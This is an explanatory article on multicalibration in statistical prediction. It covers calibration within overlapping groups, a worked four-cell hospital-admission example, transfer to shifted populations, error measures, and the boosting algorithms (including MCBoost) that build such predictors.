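# Multicalibration and predictions for unknown populations

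## What is a calibrated prediction, and what can it hide?

Multicalibration is a condition on the probabilities that a statistical model assigns to people, such as the probability that a borrower will repay a loan or that a patient will die within fifteen years. It strengthens calibration, an older condition best known from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Multicalibration requires the same agreement within many groups of people at once, and the groups may overlap. Computer scientists proposed it in 2017 to protect against unfair predictions. About five years later, researchers began using it in statistics to draw conclusions about one population from data on another. Both uses address the same weakness of ordinary calibration, which is that predictions can match outcomes across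 a whole population but not within particular groups.

### Predictors and true probabilities

A predictor is a function that takes an individual's recorded features, such as age, sex, region and smoking status, and returns a predicted probability or an expected amount. Statisticians call these features covariates and write them as X. The outcome, Y, is what the predictor tries to predict. When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the average of Y over a group is the share of the group to whom it happened.

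Now take everyone who has exactly the covariates x. The share of these people with Y = 1 is the true conditional probability at x, or in symbols

p\*(x) = E[Y | X = x],

where E stands for an average and the bar for "among those with". It seems natural to call a predictor good if it comes close to p\*. The trouble, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out, is that nobody observes p\*. A lender sees that a borrower repaid, and never sees that the borrower had a 0.7 chance of repaying. If the covariates are few, the lender can average over many borrowers who share them. With a few dozen covariates there may be no two borrowers alike.

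The "true" probability p\* defined above is relative to the covariates on record. If the lender starts to record one more feature, p\* can change, so it describes a population together with a list of covariates, not a hidden property of a single person. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, similarly define their benchmark as the probability of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. These definitions require less than the one the statistician Dawid questioned in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He doubted that anyone could pick out a set of days that were identical in all relevant respects and take the frequency of rain on those days as the true chance of rain, or that two forecasters would agree on which days belonged in the set.

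### What calibration requires

Calibration swaps the comparison with p\*, which nobody can make directly, for one that data can settle. Collect all the individuals to whom the predictor p gives the value v, and look at their average outcome. The predictor is calibrated if that average is v, for every value v that it ever gives:

E[Y | p(X) = v] = v.

Dawid describes checking calibration by plotting the observed frequency against the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Experienced weather forecasters do rather well on this check.

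Calibration matters to people who have to act on predictions. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew that the chance of rain was q would compare the expected losses, 0.1 × (1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9 × q without it, and would take the umbrella whenever q was at least 0.1. For someone who has only a calibrated forecast, the best rule is to apply the same threshold to the forecast, because it rains on a fraction v of the days with forecast v. This reasoning fails for an uncalibrated forecast, because it might rain on a third of the days with a forecast of 5 percent.

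But many different predictors can be calibrated for the same population. One forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent and another at 30, and both can be calibrated, since each figure is an average over a different set of days. The extreme case is the constant predictor, which ignores the covariates and gives everyone the overall average outcome. Everyone receives the same prediction, and it equals their average outcome by construction, so the constant predictor is perfectly calibrated, just as p\* is.

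Forecasters already know this. Dawid remarked that a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated, and he considered calibration necessary but not sufficient for good forecasts. For the same reason, Wu, Cui and colleagues call calibration a relatively weak property in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024).

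### Four cells

It would be easy to conclude that the constant predictor is merely uninformative, and that checking calibration separately for the groups one cares about would expose it. The following example shows otherwise. Suppose that the covariates are location and age, each with two values, and that the outcome is a hospital admission within the next year. The four combinations, or cells, each hold a quarter of the population, with these true outcome rates:

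| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rural | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented, and real data would probably show a weaker pattern than this one, where age raises the risk in town and lowers it in the country. The overall average risk is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4, so a predictor that gives everyone 0.4 is calibrated.

An analyst concerned about particular groups might check them one at a time. The average outcome is (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4 for urban people and (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 for rural people. It is also 0.4 for the young and for the old. The constant predictor is therefore calibrated in the whole population and in all four groups. Yet its prediction is 0.2 too high for the urban young and the rural old, and 0.2 too low for the urban old and the rural young. These errors cancel in each of the four groups because each contains one cell of each kind, and the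 two cells are equal in size.

A linear regression with one term for location and one for age, fitted to this population by least squares, also predicts 0.4 for everyone, because neither feature helps predict the outcome without the other. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, explain that a fitted linear model's errors average out along every feature in the model, including group indicators, but that the groups that matter in practice are often intersections. A more flexible method could easily find the pattern in the table, but flexible methods do not always solve the problem. In Ye and Li's simulations, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but could still show more bias within subgroups.

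Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect the errors in the four-cell example. Gopalan and Hu give the standard decomposition of the average squared error into the squared distance between the prediction and p\* and the randomness that would remain even if one knew p\*. For the constant predictor, the total is 0.24, of which 0.20 is randomness and only 0.04 comes from the prediction being wrong in every cell. The analyst sees the 0.24 but can't tell from it how much each part contributes.

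The same problem can occur with decisions instead of probabilities. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population in which race (black or white) and gender are evenly and independently distributed, and a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, but no black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and found milder versions when they applied standard learning methods to real datasets.

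*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) examined two risk scores in clinical use, one for cardiovascular disease and one for fractures, each on the records of more than a million patients. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the subpopulations defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

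### The same predictor in another population

So far, the predictor has been used only in the population where the analyst checked it, but people often want conclusions about a different population. The source population is the one that supplied the labelled data, which are records containing both covariates and outcomes. The target population is the one we want to draw conclusions about. In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues give the example of studying medical trends in the United States. Data from a single hospital are cheap and easy to collect, but its patients may not resemble those in the country as a whole.

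We may have covariates but no outcomes for the target population. For example, a health authority may know the age and address of everyone in a district but not who will need a hospital bed next year. The obvious approach is to run the source-trained predictor on each resident and average the predictions.

Whether this works depends on how the two populations differ. Under covariate shift, the mix of covariates differs between source and target, but the outcome's distribution given the covariates does not. In the example, an urban old person has a 0.6 chance of admission in either population, but the target has more or fewer such people. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) gives the example of sample surveys, where the people surveyed can have a different mix of covariates from the population the survey is supposed to describe.

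Suppose, then, that 70 percent of the target is urban old and that each of the other cells has 10 percent. The true average outcome there is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

The constant predictor still gives 0.40. In a district of 10,000 people a planner would prepare for 4,000 patients, and 5,200 would come.

Only the share of people in each cell has changed. In the source, half of the people were in cells where the prediction is 0.2 too low and half in cells where it is 0.2 too high. In the target those shares are 80 percent and 20 percent, so the prediction is too low by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average. The predictor was calibrated in the source because the errors happened to balance in that particular mix of people. They also balance in some other mixes. For example, a district that is 80 percent urban, with as many young people as old in both town and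 country, still has an average of 0.4, so the planner's prediction would be right on average. An analyst who has checked only the overall figure and the four groups cannot tell whether the errors will balance in the next district.

Covariate shift is a strong assumption, because it requires the outcome's distribution given the covariates to be the same in the source and the target. Kim and colleagues make this assumption, and it holds in the four-cell example. If the urban old in the target had an admission rate of 0.3, perhaps because their clinics were better, that distribution would differ, which is called concept shift. Wu and colleagues regard concept shift as common in practice, since data often lack variables that influence the outcome. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, add that if the target contains kinds of people who are absent from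 the source, the source data do not determine an outcome rate for them, and the usual measure of concept shift is no longer well defined.

Real predictors do miss averages in new populations by wide margins, though it is usually hard to tell which kind of shift caused the error. In *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes*, researchers applied three published diabetes models to an Asian cohort of 1,401 people. Over 13 years, 7.8 percent developed the disease, while the models had predicted 13.5, 9.8 and 2.0 percent. *Against reflexive recalibration* reviews similar errors in the Framingham model of heart disease risk. Its developers worked with a predominantly white population, and later studies found that it overestimated the risk of Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women and underestimated that of Indigenous Australians. The review criticizes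 researchers' tendency to adjust the numbers without asking why they were off. Such gaps could come from a different mix of risk factors or from a different relation between those factors and the disease.

### Two concerns about one failure

One concern is unfair treatment. Suppose a clinic offers preventive home visits to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 0.5. It would visit the urban old and the rural young if it used the true rates, but with the constant predictor it would visit nobody, so those two groups would miss out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender who gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying, because few people there repay on average and it is more profitable to study other customers. If that probability is the community's true average, the predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy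 members still get no loans.

The other concern, the planner's, is drawing a wrong conclusion about a new population. The estimate of 0.40 can be useless even if nobody in the district suffers discrimination.

In a 2017 paper, published at a conference in 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues addressed the concern about fairness by introducing multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large family of overlapping groups. In January 2022, Kim and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, showed that the same requirement can protect the accuracy of estimated averages in target populations that the analyst did not know in advance.

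## What does multicalibration require beyond ordinary calibration?

The constant predictor in the four-cell example has the right average among urban, rural, young and old people, but it is wrong in every cell. A stronger condition than calibration must specify which groups to check and what to check within them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues fix a family C of groups before training and define a weak and a strong condition on it. Each group has a group function c(X), which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.

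### Right on average and right at each value

The weak condition is multiaccuracy. In every group, the average prediction must match the average outcome up to a tolerance α:

|E[c(X)(Y − p(X))]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Here Y − p(X) is the error for one person, and multiplying by c(X) removes everyone outside the group. Multicalibration requires the same thing separately among the people who receive each prediction v:

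|E[c(X)(Y − p(X)) | p(X) = v]| ≤ α for every c in C and every v.

With α = 0, members of each group who receive the prediction 0.3 must have an average outcome of exactly 0.3, and likewise for every other predicted value. If the family of groups includes the whole population, as it normally does, a multicalibrated predictor is also calibrated in the ordinary sense.

A predictor can be multiaccurate without even being calibrated. Suppose a predictor swaps the rates in the four cells, giving 0.6 to the urban young and the rural old, whose true rate is 0.2, and 0.2 to the urban old and the rural young, whose true rate is 0.6. Its average prediction is 0.4 in each of the urban, rural, young and old groups, which matches the true rate, so it is multiaccurate for these groups with no error. But it isn't calibrated, because the people who receive 0.6 have a true rate of 0.2.

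Infinitely many predictors are multiaccurate for this family. If a predictor assigns any number a between 0 and 0.8 to the urban young and the rural old, and 0.8 − a to the other two cells, its average in every group is 0.4. Only two of these predictors are multicalibrated: the true rates (a = 0.2) and the constant predictor (a = 0.4). The constant predictor passes because it is calibrated in each of the four groups, so multicalibration over these groups would not have prevented the planner from preparing too few beds. Adding the urban old to the family would have prevented this, because the constant predictor assigns 0.4 to a group whose rate is 0.6. A claim that a predictor is multicalibrated therefore means little unless we know the family.

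Multicalibration is also more than multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration put together. Suppose that two clinics have equally many patients, that half of the patients in each clinic receive the prediction 0.3 and half 0.5, and that the outcome rates (again invented) are these:

| | Rate where the prediction is 0.3 | Rate where the prediction is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clinic B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

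Across both clinics, patients with a prediction of 0.3 have an average rate of 0.3, and patients with a prediction of 0.5 have an average rate of 0.5, so the predictor is calibrated. Its average prediction is also correct within each clinic. But at clinic A it gives different predictions to patients with the same risk, and at clinic B it understates a real difference in risk. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an extreme version of the fault at clinic A, in which everyone in a group has a probability of one half, but the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest.

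### Which groups belong in the family

One person usually belongs to many groups. An old woman in a village belongs to the groups of old people, rural people, women and old rural women. If the groups were disjoint, an analyst could recalibrate each one separately. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, points out that this fails when groups overlap or are too numerous to list. If the analyst raises the predictions for rural people and then lowers them for old people, old rural people receive both corrections, and the second can make the rural average wrong again.

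Overlap between groups is hard to avoid, because errors can occur in the intersections. The groups also need not involve race, sex or other protected characteristics. In the example of the lender who gives a whole community the same low score, the family of groups has to include its creditworthy members, whatever combination of recorded features identifies them.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration on every large enough group whose membership a bounded computation can work out from a person's recorded data. These could be all groups defined by combinations of four attributes, or by decision trees up to a certain depth. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million ways to pick four and fix their values. To explain the restriction, they imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then produces a group that did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may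 have overlooked these people, or they may have been lucky. Anyone can assemble a group of lucky people afterwards, and no predictor could have been calibrated on it in advance.

The true probabilities p\* meet all the conditions of multicalibration at once, even when there are millions of them, as long as group membership depends only on covariates. Such a group contains either everyone with the covariates x or nobody with them, and the average outcome of these people is p\*(x). Among the members with p\*(X) = v, the average outcome is therefore v for every covariate profile, and so it is also v for all of these members together. The argument fails if membership depends on the outcome. Among borrowers who repaid, for example, the average outcome is 1 whatever p\* was.

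Nobody observes p\*, so this does not provide a way to build a predictor. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a much simpler predictor can also be multicalibrated. Its required complexity depends on the computations that define the groups, the size of the smallest group and the tolerance, but not on the complexity of p\*.

This only helps if the family is limited. A family of all possible groups would include everyone whose prediction is too high as one group and everyone whose prediction is too low as another. Errors within each of these groups have the same sign and cannot cancel, so even multiaccuracy would limit the average distance between p and p\* to at most 2α. The constant predictor in the four cells has an average error of 0.2, with 0.1 coming from each of the two groups. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) make the same observation in *Outcome Indistinguishability* about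 tests that may pick out any subset of people. Requiring calibration in every possible group would amount to requiring perfect prediction, which cannot be learned from a limited sample.

### Variants of the definition

Papers use the word multicalibration for different conditions. *Universal adaptability* (Kim and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) uses it for multiaccuracy, the weaker condition that does not condition on the predicted value, p(X) = v. Ye and Li, who cite that paper, also average over groups without conditioning on the predicted value. The PNAS theorem about new populations is therefore about multiaccuracy.

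Group functions can also take values other than 0 and 1. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) allows any number between 0 and 1, so c(X) could be the probability that a person with covariates X answers a survey. Such weights matter for transferring predictions between populations, because reweighting one population can make it resemble another. Okoroafor uses +1 for members and −1 for everyone else, which changes the measured error by at most a factor of 3 if the family of groups includes the whole population.

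It matters much more whether α limits the average error within a group or that error multiplied by the group's share of the population. Both formulas above limit the multiplied error, since people outside the group contribute zeros to the average. Under multiaccuracy with α = 0.01, the average error can be at most 0.01 for the whole population and 0.1 for a group with 10 percent of it. A group with 1 percent can have any error, so everyone in it could receive the prediction 0 and have the outcome 1.

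In the original definition of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, α limits the average error among the group's members who receive a given value, so a small group has the same protection as a large one. They chose this form because, if the error were weighted by the share of the population receiving that value, a predictor could meet the condition by spreading its predictions over many values. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a predictor that assigns each person one of 1/α values at random. Only a fraction α of the population receives any one value, so the weighted condition holds however wrong the predictions are.

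Multiplying a per-group tolerance by the group's share of the population gives the size-weighted tolerance. To keep the average error below 0.05 in a group with 2 percent of the population, the size-weighted tolerance for multiaccuracy has to be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Even the original definition can leave out up to a fraction α of a group, because it ignores predicted values that very few members receive, which could not be checked with a small sample.

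**Ordinary and swap error.** Okoroafor measures a predictor's error by adding up its size-weighted errors over all predicted values. The ordinary error is this sum for the single worst group, while the swap error uses the worst group at each value. Suppose the groups are ten clinics, and each clinic has biased predictions at only one value, a different value for each clinic, with the same bias everywhere. The ordinary error is then the bias at one clinic, and the swap error is ten times as large. The swap error is never larger than the ordinary error multiplied by the number of predicted values. Rounding the predictions to a coarser grid narrows the gap and turns an ordinary error of ε into a swap error on the order of √ε.

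**Low-degree versions.** Gopalan and colleagues define a series of conditions between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration. They multiply each person's error by a weight w that depends on the prediction:

|E[c(X) · w(p(X)) · (Y − p(X))]| ≤ α.

If w is always 1, the condition is multiaccuracy. Full multicalibration requires the condition to hold for every w that is 1 for predictions in a short interval and 0 elsewhere. Degree-k multicalibration requires it to hold when w is each of the powers 1, p, p², …, p^(k−1). The degree-2 version therefore adds one requirement per group to multiaccuracy, that E[c(X) · p(X) · (Y − p(X))] be close to zero.

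For the predictors that give a to two of the four cells and 0.8 − a to the others, the new average over the whole population is −(a − 0.2)(a − 0.4). It is zero only for the true rates and the constant predictor, the same two that full multicalibration leaves. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that if the degree-2 condition holds exactly, the predictions within a group never vary more than the true probabilities do. The condition makes the group averages of p² and p·p\* equal, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is impossible if p² has a larger average than p\*². At clinic A, where everyone has the same risk, all patients would have to receive the same prediction, which multiaccuracy does not require.

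Degree 2 can still miss errors. Suppose that equal numbers of people receive predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and that their true rates are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.65. The errors of +0.05, −0.10 and +0.05 cancel, and they still cancel when multiplied by the predictions. A clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.35 would wrongly treat the middle third. Degree 3 detects these errors, but lower degrees need less data, especially when there are more than two possible outcomes.

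### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork and colleagues interpret these conditions without relying on p\*. They imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. Either all the outcomes are real, or a computer has drawn them from the predictions, so that a patient with a prediction of 0.7 survives in 70 percent of draws. The board applies a test that returns yes or no for each file. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests if each test returns yes about equally often on real and simulated files.

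If the files contain only covariates and outcomes, passing all the tests is essentially multiaccuracy. For the predictor that has the four cells the wrong way round, the test "urban and admitted" holds for 20 percent of the real files and 20 percent of the simulated ones. If the files also show the prediction, the board can test for "prediction 0.6 and admitted". That holds for 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of the real files and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the simulated ones, so the board can tell them apart. Passing all tests of this kind, for all groups in the family, is essentially multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the tests and being multicalibrated imply each other for closely matching families of tests and groups, with some loss in the tolerance.

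They also define two stricter levels. The board may ask for the program's predictions on other patients at the first, and may read its code at the second. Under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, sometimes no predictor of manageable size can pass at these levels.

A multicalibrated prediction passes every test in the family, but it can still be far from a person's own chance of the outcome. Suppose that every outcome is already determined, yes for half of the people and no for the other half, and that no feasible computation on the covariates can distinguish the two halves. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone then passes every feasible test, although it differs from p\* by 0.5 for each person.

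### Measuring the error on real data

An analyst has a finite dataset with one outcome per person, and the predictor may never give the same value twice. Analysts therefore usually sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome for each group in each bin. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors can cancel within a bin. If people with a prediction of 0.42 have an outcome rate of 0.48, and equally many people with a prediction of 0.48 have an outcome rate of 0.42, the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

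Narrower bins contain fewer people, so chance has a larger effect on their observed rates. In a cell of 100 people who all have a true rate of 0.4, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.05. Among 1,000 such cells, the largest difference will be around 0.17, even if every prediction is exactly right. Dai and colleagues checked this effect using simulated prediction tasks, such as whether a company will default, in which they knew the exact probabilities. When they applied the usual estimator of multicalibration error to these probabilities, it still returned a positive error.

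Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. The standard measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between prediction and outcome over all predicted values. Gopalan and Hu observe that it can jump when the predictions barely change. The constant predictor in the four cells has an error of zero. Raising its prediction to 0.401 for the urban old and the rural young, and lowering it to 0.399 for the others, increases the error to about 0.2, because people with the prediction 0.401 now have a rate of 0.6. The same change moves the degree-2 average by only about 0.0002.

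Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, measure calibration error in each group without using bins. They order the people in a group from lowest to highest prediction and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the size of the group. The group's score is the difference between the highest and lowest values of this total, which is also the largest total error over any range of predictions. For the predictor with the four cells the wrong way round, the total rises to 0.2 over the people with a prediction of 0.2 and falls back to zero over those with a prediction of 0.6. The score is therefore 0.2, although the average error is zero.

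If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, the running total is a random walk, so its typical size is easy to calculate. For 10,000 people with predictions near 0.4, a perfectly calibrated predictor would score about 0.008 by chance alone. The method does not remove the jump, though. The predictor that gives 0.399 and 0.401 scores about 0.1.

To combine the groups' scores, Guy and colleagues divide each score by its noise level, rescale the results so that the whole population keeps its original score, and report the largest. The noise level of a group with 1 percent of the population is about ten times that of the whole, so a score of 0.2 in that group counts as 0.02. It would count as 0.2 under the strict definition and as 0.002 with weighting by size. In tests on two standard datasets, one from the American Community Survey, the combined measure became noisy without this adjustment. With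 the adjustment, the measure can be low even when there is a serious error in a small group.

All of this assumes a list of groups short enough to check one by one. With millions of groups, someone checking another person's predictor has to search for the worst group. Okoroafor shows that a routine that finds the group that best fits weighted data is enough to estimate the swap error efficiently. For some families of groups on which that routine is fast, estimating the ordinary error even roughly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. For these families, training a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier than estimating the ordinary error of someone else's.

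## How is a multicalibrated predictor built?

If an analyst discovers that a predictor is too low for the urban old, the obvious remedy is to raise their predictions. The 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeats this remedy until no group in the family needs it. The algorithm takes labelled data, the family of groups, a tolerance α and a starting predictor, which can simply give everyone 0.5. It then proceeds as follows:

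1. Divide the predictions into ranges of equal width λ, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. Pick a group and a range, and take the group's members whose current predictions lie in that range. Skip them if they make up less than a fraction αλ of the group.
3. Estimate their average outcome from the labelled data. If it differs from their average prediction by more than about α, add the difference to each of their predictions, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
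4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all groups and ranges until a complete pass finds nothing to correct.
5. Give everyone in the same range the average prediction of that range.

A simpler version has no ranges. It compares averages over whole groups and ends with a multiaccurate predictor.

Each correction is a short rule, such as "if the person is rural and the current prediction is between 0.3 and 0.4, add 0.07". To predict for a new person, a computer starts from 0.5 and applies the rules in order. The number of rules is limited no matter how complicated p\* is. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this limit to prove that a fairly simple multicalibrated predictor always exists.

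### Why the corrections come to an end

It isn't obvious that the procedure ever stops. Corrections for overlapping groups can undo each other, and the algorithm might go round in circles. The proof that it doesn't uses a quantity that falls with every correction, the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities:

D(p) = E[(p\*(X) − p(X))²].

Nobody can compute D, because nobody observes p\*, but the proof only needs D to exist.

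Suppose that a group function c, with values between −1 and 1, has a violation of at least α, so that E[c(X)(Y − p(X))] ≥ α. The function can include a range. For example, it can be 1 for rural people whose current prediction is between 0.3 and 0.4, and 0 for everyone else. If their predictions are too high instead of too low, use −1 in place of 1. Because c depends only on the covariates, the average stays the same if p\*(X) replaces Y. Now add α·c(X) to every prediction. Multiplying out the squares gives

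D(p) − D(p + αc) = 2α · E[c(X)(p\*(X) − p(X))] − α² · E[c(X)²].

The first average on the right is at least α and the second is at most 1, so D falls by at least 2α² − α² = α². Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 never increases D, because p\* lies between 0 and 1. D starts at no more than 1 and is never negative, so at most 1/α² corrections are possible. If every prediction starts at 0.5, D is at most 0.25, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows at most 2,500 corrections, regardless of how many groups the family contains.

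*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) proves a general version of this argument that also covers errors other than Y − p(X). An analyst can use it, for example, to construct prediction intervals that contain the outcome equally often in every group.

The limit of 1/α² applies when α is the size-weighted tolerance. The original definition protects small groups as strictly as large ones, which raises the limit to the order of 1/(α³λγ), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. One step may correct predictions for only a fraction αλγ of the population, and removing an average error of α for that fraction reduces D by only α² × αλγ. If α and λ are 0.1 and γ is 0.05, an algorithm that starts from predictions of 0.5 makes at most 50,000 corrections, compared with at most 25 for a size-weighted tolerance of 0.1.

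The same argument shows that each correction improves accuracy. The average squared error differs from D only by the randomness that remains even with p\*, so a correction reduces the error by as much as it reduces D. The averaging in step 5 can add a little error back, but less if the ranges are narrow. All of this assumes accurate estimates of the group averages. With limited data, the corrections can fit noise.

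Since the argument works from any starting point, the algorithm can also correct an existing predictor, such as a hospital's risk score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues recommend adding the score's own value ranges to the family of groups. They prove that D then falls by at least the average squared change in the predictions, minus 4α + λ. For example, if every prediction moves by 0.2, the average squared change is 0.04. With α and λ both at 0.005, D must fall by at least 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.015, so a change this large always improves the predictor. An analyst with several candidate predictors can add the value ranges of all of them. The resulting predictor can then have a squared error at most 6α above that of the best candidate.

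### The four cells, corrected one at a time

In the four-cell example, the constant predictor of 0.4 is off by 0.2 in every cell, so D is 0.04. If the family contains only the whole population and the urban, rural, young and old groups, the algorithm stops immediately, because the predictor is already calibrated in all of them.

Now add the urban old to the family. One possible sequence of corrections is this:

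| Group | Its members still at 0.4 | New prediction | D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban old | Urban old | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Urban | Urban young | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Old | Rural old | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Rural | Rural young | 0.6 | 0 |

Each correction reduces the average squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so the four corrections reduce it from 0.24 to 0.20, which no predictor can remove. Adding one intersection to the family was enough to correct all four cells. Once the prediction for the urban old has moved to 0.6, the only urban people still predicted at 0.4 are the young, and the algorithm can detect that their prediction is too high.

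The version without ranges takes longer. After raising the predictions for the urban old to 0.6, it finds an average prediction of 0.5 among urban people, whose true rate is 0.4, and lowers all their predictions by 0.1. This puts the urban old at 0.5, so they need another correction. The second correction interferes with the first because the groups overlap, but D still falls, from 0.03 to 0.025. The predictions approach the true rates in ever smaller steps, and the algorithm stops when the remaining violations are within the tolerance.

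### From checking groups to fitting a regression

The number of corrections does not depend on the number of groups, but the time needed to find each correction does. The 2018 algorithm checks the groups one by one. For the 3.7 million groups defined by four of 50 yes-or-no attributes, a single pass requires about 37 million averages, one for each group in each of ten ranges of predictions.

An analyst can replace this search with a regression that predicts the residuals Y − p(X), the current predictor's errors, from the covariates. The violation E[c(X)(Y − p(X))] measures how closely c follows these residuals. If the fitted function h predicts them better than zero does, the average of h(X)(Y − p(X)) must be positive, so h is a weighted group on which the predictor is biased. Adding a multiple of h to the predictions then reduces the bias. A procedure that searches for such a function is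 called an auditor.

MCBoost, the method Kim and colleagues used in their study of new populations, works in this way. The name refers to boosting, a technique that builds an accurate predictor by adding up many simple ones, each of which corrects the errors left by the others. The following version for squared error follows Ye and Li:

```
Input: starting predictor p, auditor A, tolerance α, step size η,
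       L ranges of predictions, maximum number of rounds B,
       labelled data in two parts, an audit set and a check set

Repeat at most B times:
    For each range l = 1, ..., L:
        Take the people in the audit set with p(X) in range l
        Fit A to their residuals Y − p(X); call the result h_l
        Set h_l(X) = 0 for everyone outside range l
        score_l = |average of h_l(X) · (Y − p(X)) in the check set|
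    h = the h_l with the highest score
    Δ = its score / square root of the average of h(X)² in the check set
    If Δ ≤ α: stop and return p
    Replace p(X) by p(X) + η · h(X), cut off at 0 and 1
Return p
```

The method uses a check set because a flexible auditor can nearly always find a pattern in the data it was fitted to. The method aims for multiaccuracy when there is a single range (L = 1) and for multicalibration when there are more.

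The auditor determines which errors MCBoost can find. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, finds errors that rise or fall steadily with the covariates. In the four-cell example, a ridge regression with one term for location and one for age finds nothing, so everyone's prediction stays at 0.4. A decision tree divides people by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a constant in each final group. A tree that uses both location and age finds the errors of −0.2 and +0.2 exactly, and MCBoost can remove them in one round with η = 1. But software that grows trees one question at a time may miss these errors, because a question about location or age alone doesn't reduce the error.

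In simulations, Ye and Li compared three auditors, starting from linear models and random forests. An auditor that could only add a constant within each range of predictions removed little of the bias within groups. Linear and tree auditors removed much more because they could use the covariates. When Ye and Li also divided the data into four demographic groups, even the constant corrections noticeably reduced the bias. Kim and colleagues corrected a random forest with ridge and tree auditors, and also found that the better choice depended on which errors mattered in the new population.

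### How hard is the search?

A regression avoids listing the groups, but it may miss one. A better auditor would run fast on any family of groups and never miss a sizeable violation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in machine learning theory.

A weak agnostic learner for a family of groups receives data on people with labels between −1 and 1. Each group is represented by a function that is +1 for members and −1 for others, and a function's correlation with the labels is the average of their product. If some group in the family has a correlation above ρ, the learner must return a function, not necessarily a group in the family, with a correlation above τ, where τ may be much smaller than ρ. "Agnostic" means the labels need not follow any rule in the family, and "weak" means a small correlation is enough.

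**From learning to multicalibration.** To use such a learner as an auditor, the algorithm labels each person in one range of predictions with half the difference between prediction and outcome, and everyone else with 0. A patient with a prediction of 0.4 gets the label −0.3 if admitted and 0.2 if not. If the predictor has a violation on a large enough group, membership in that group correlates with these labels or with their negatives. The learner then returns a function that also correlates with them, and the algorithm uses it to correct the predictions. Each correction lowers D, because the argument above applies to any function that correlates with the errors, even one outside the family.

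The algorithm does not loop over the groups, and its total running time is the learner's time multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α, 1/λ and 1/γ. That polynomial can be large. For example, when α and λ are 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the learner has to detect a correlation of only 0.000025.

**From multicalibration to learning.** Suppose someone has a fast algorithm for multicalibration and wants to solve a learning problem with labels of +1 and −1. They train a predictor of the labels that is multicalibrated on the family and on the whole population, then guess +1 wherever the prediction is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. People with a prediction of 0.3 have an average label of about 0.3, so the guess +1 is right more often than wrong. In general, the correlation between guesses and labels is about the average absolute value of the predictions. If a large group in the family correlates with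 the labels, and the labels average about zero overall, then the group's average label must be well away from zero. The predictions within the group must have about the same average, so they can't all be near zero, and the guesses therefore correlate with the labels. If the group is very small, or the labels don't average about zero, guessing the same label for everyone is enough to correlate with the labels.

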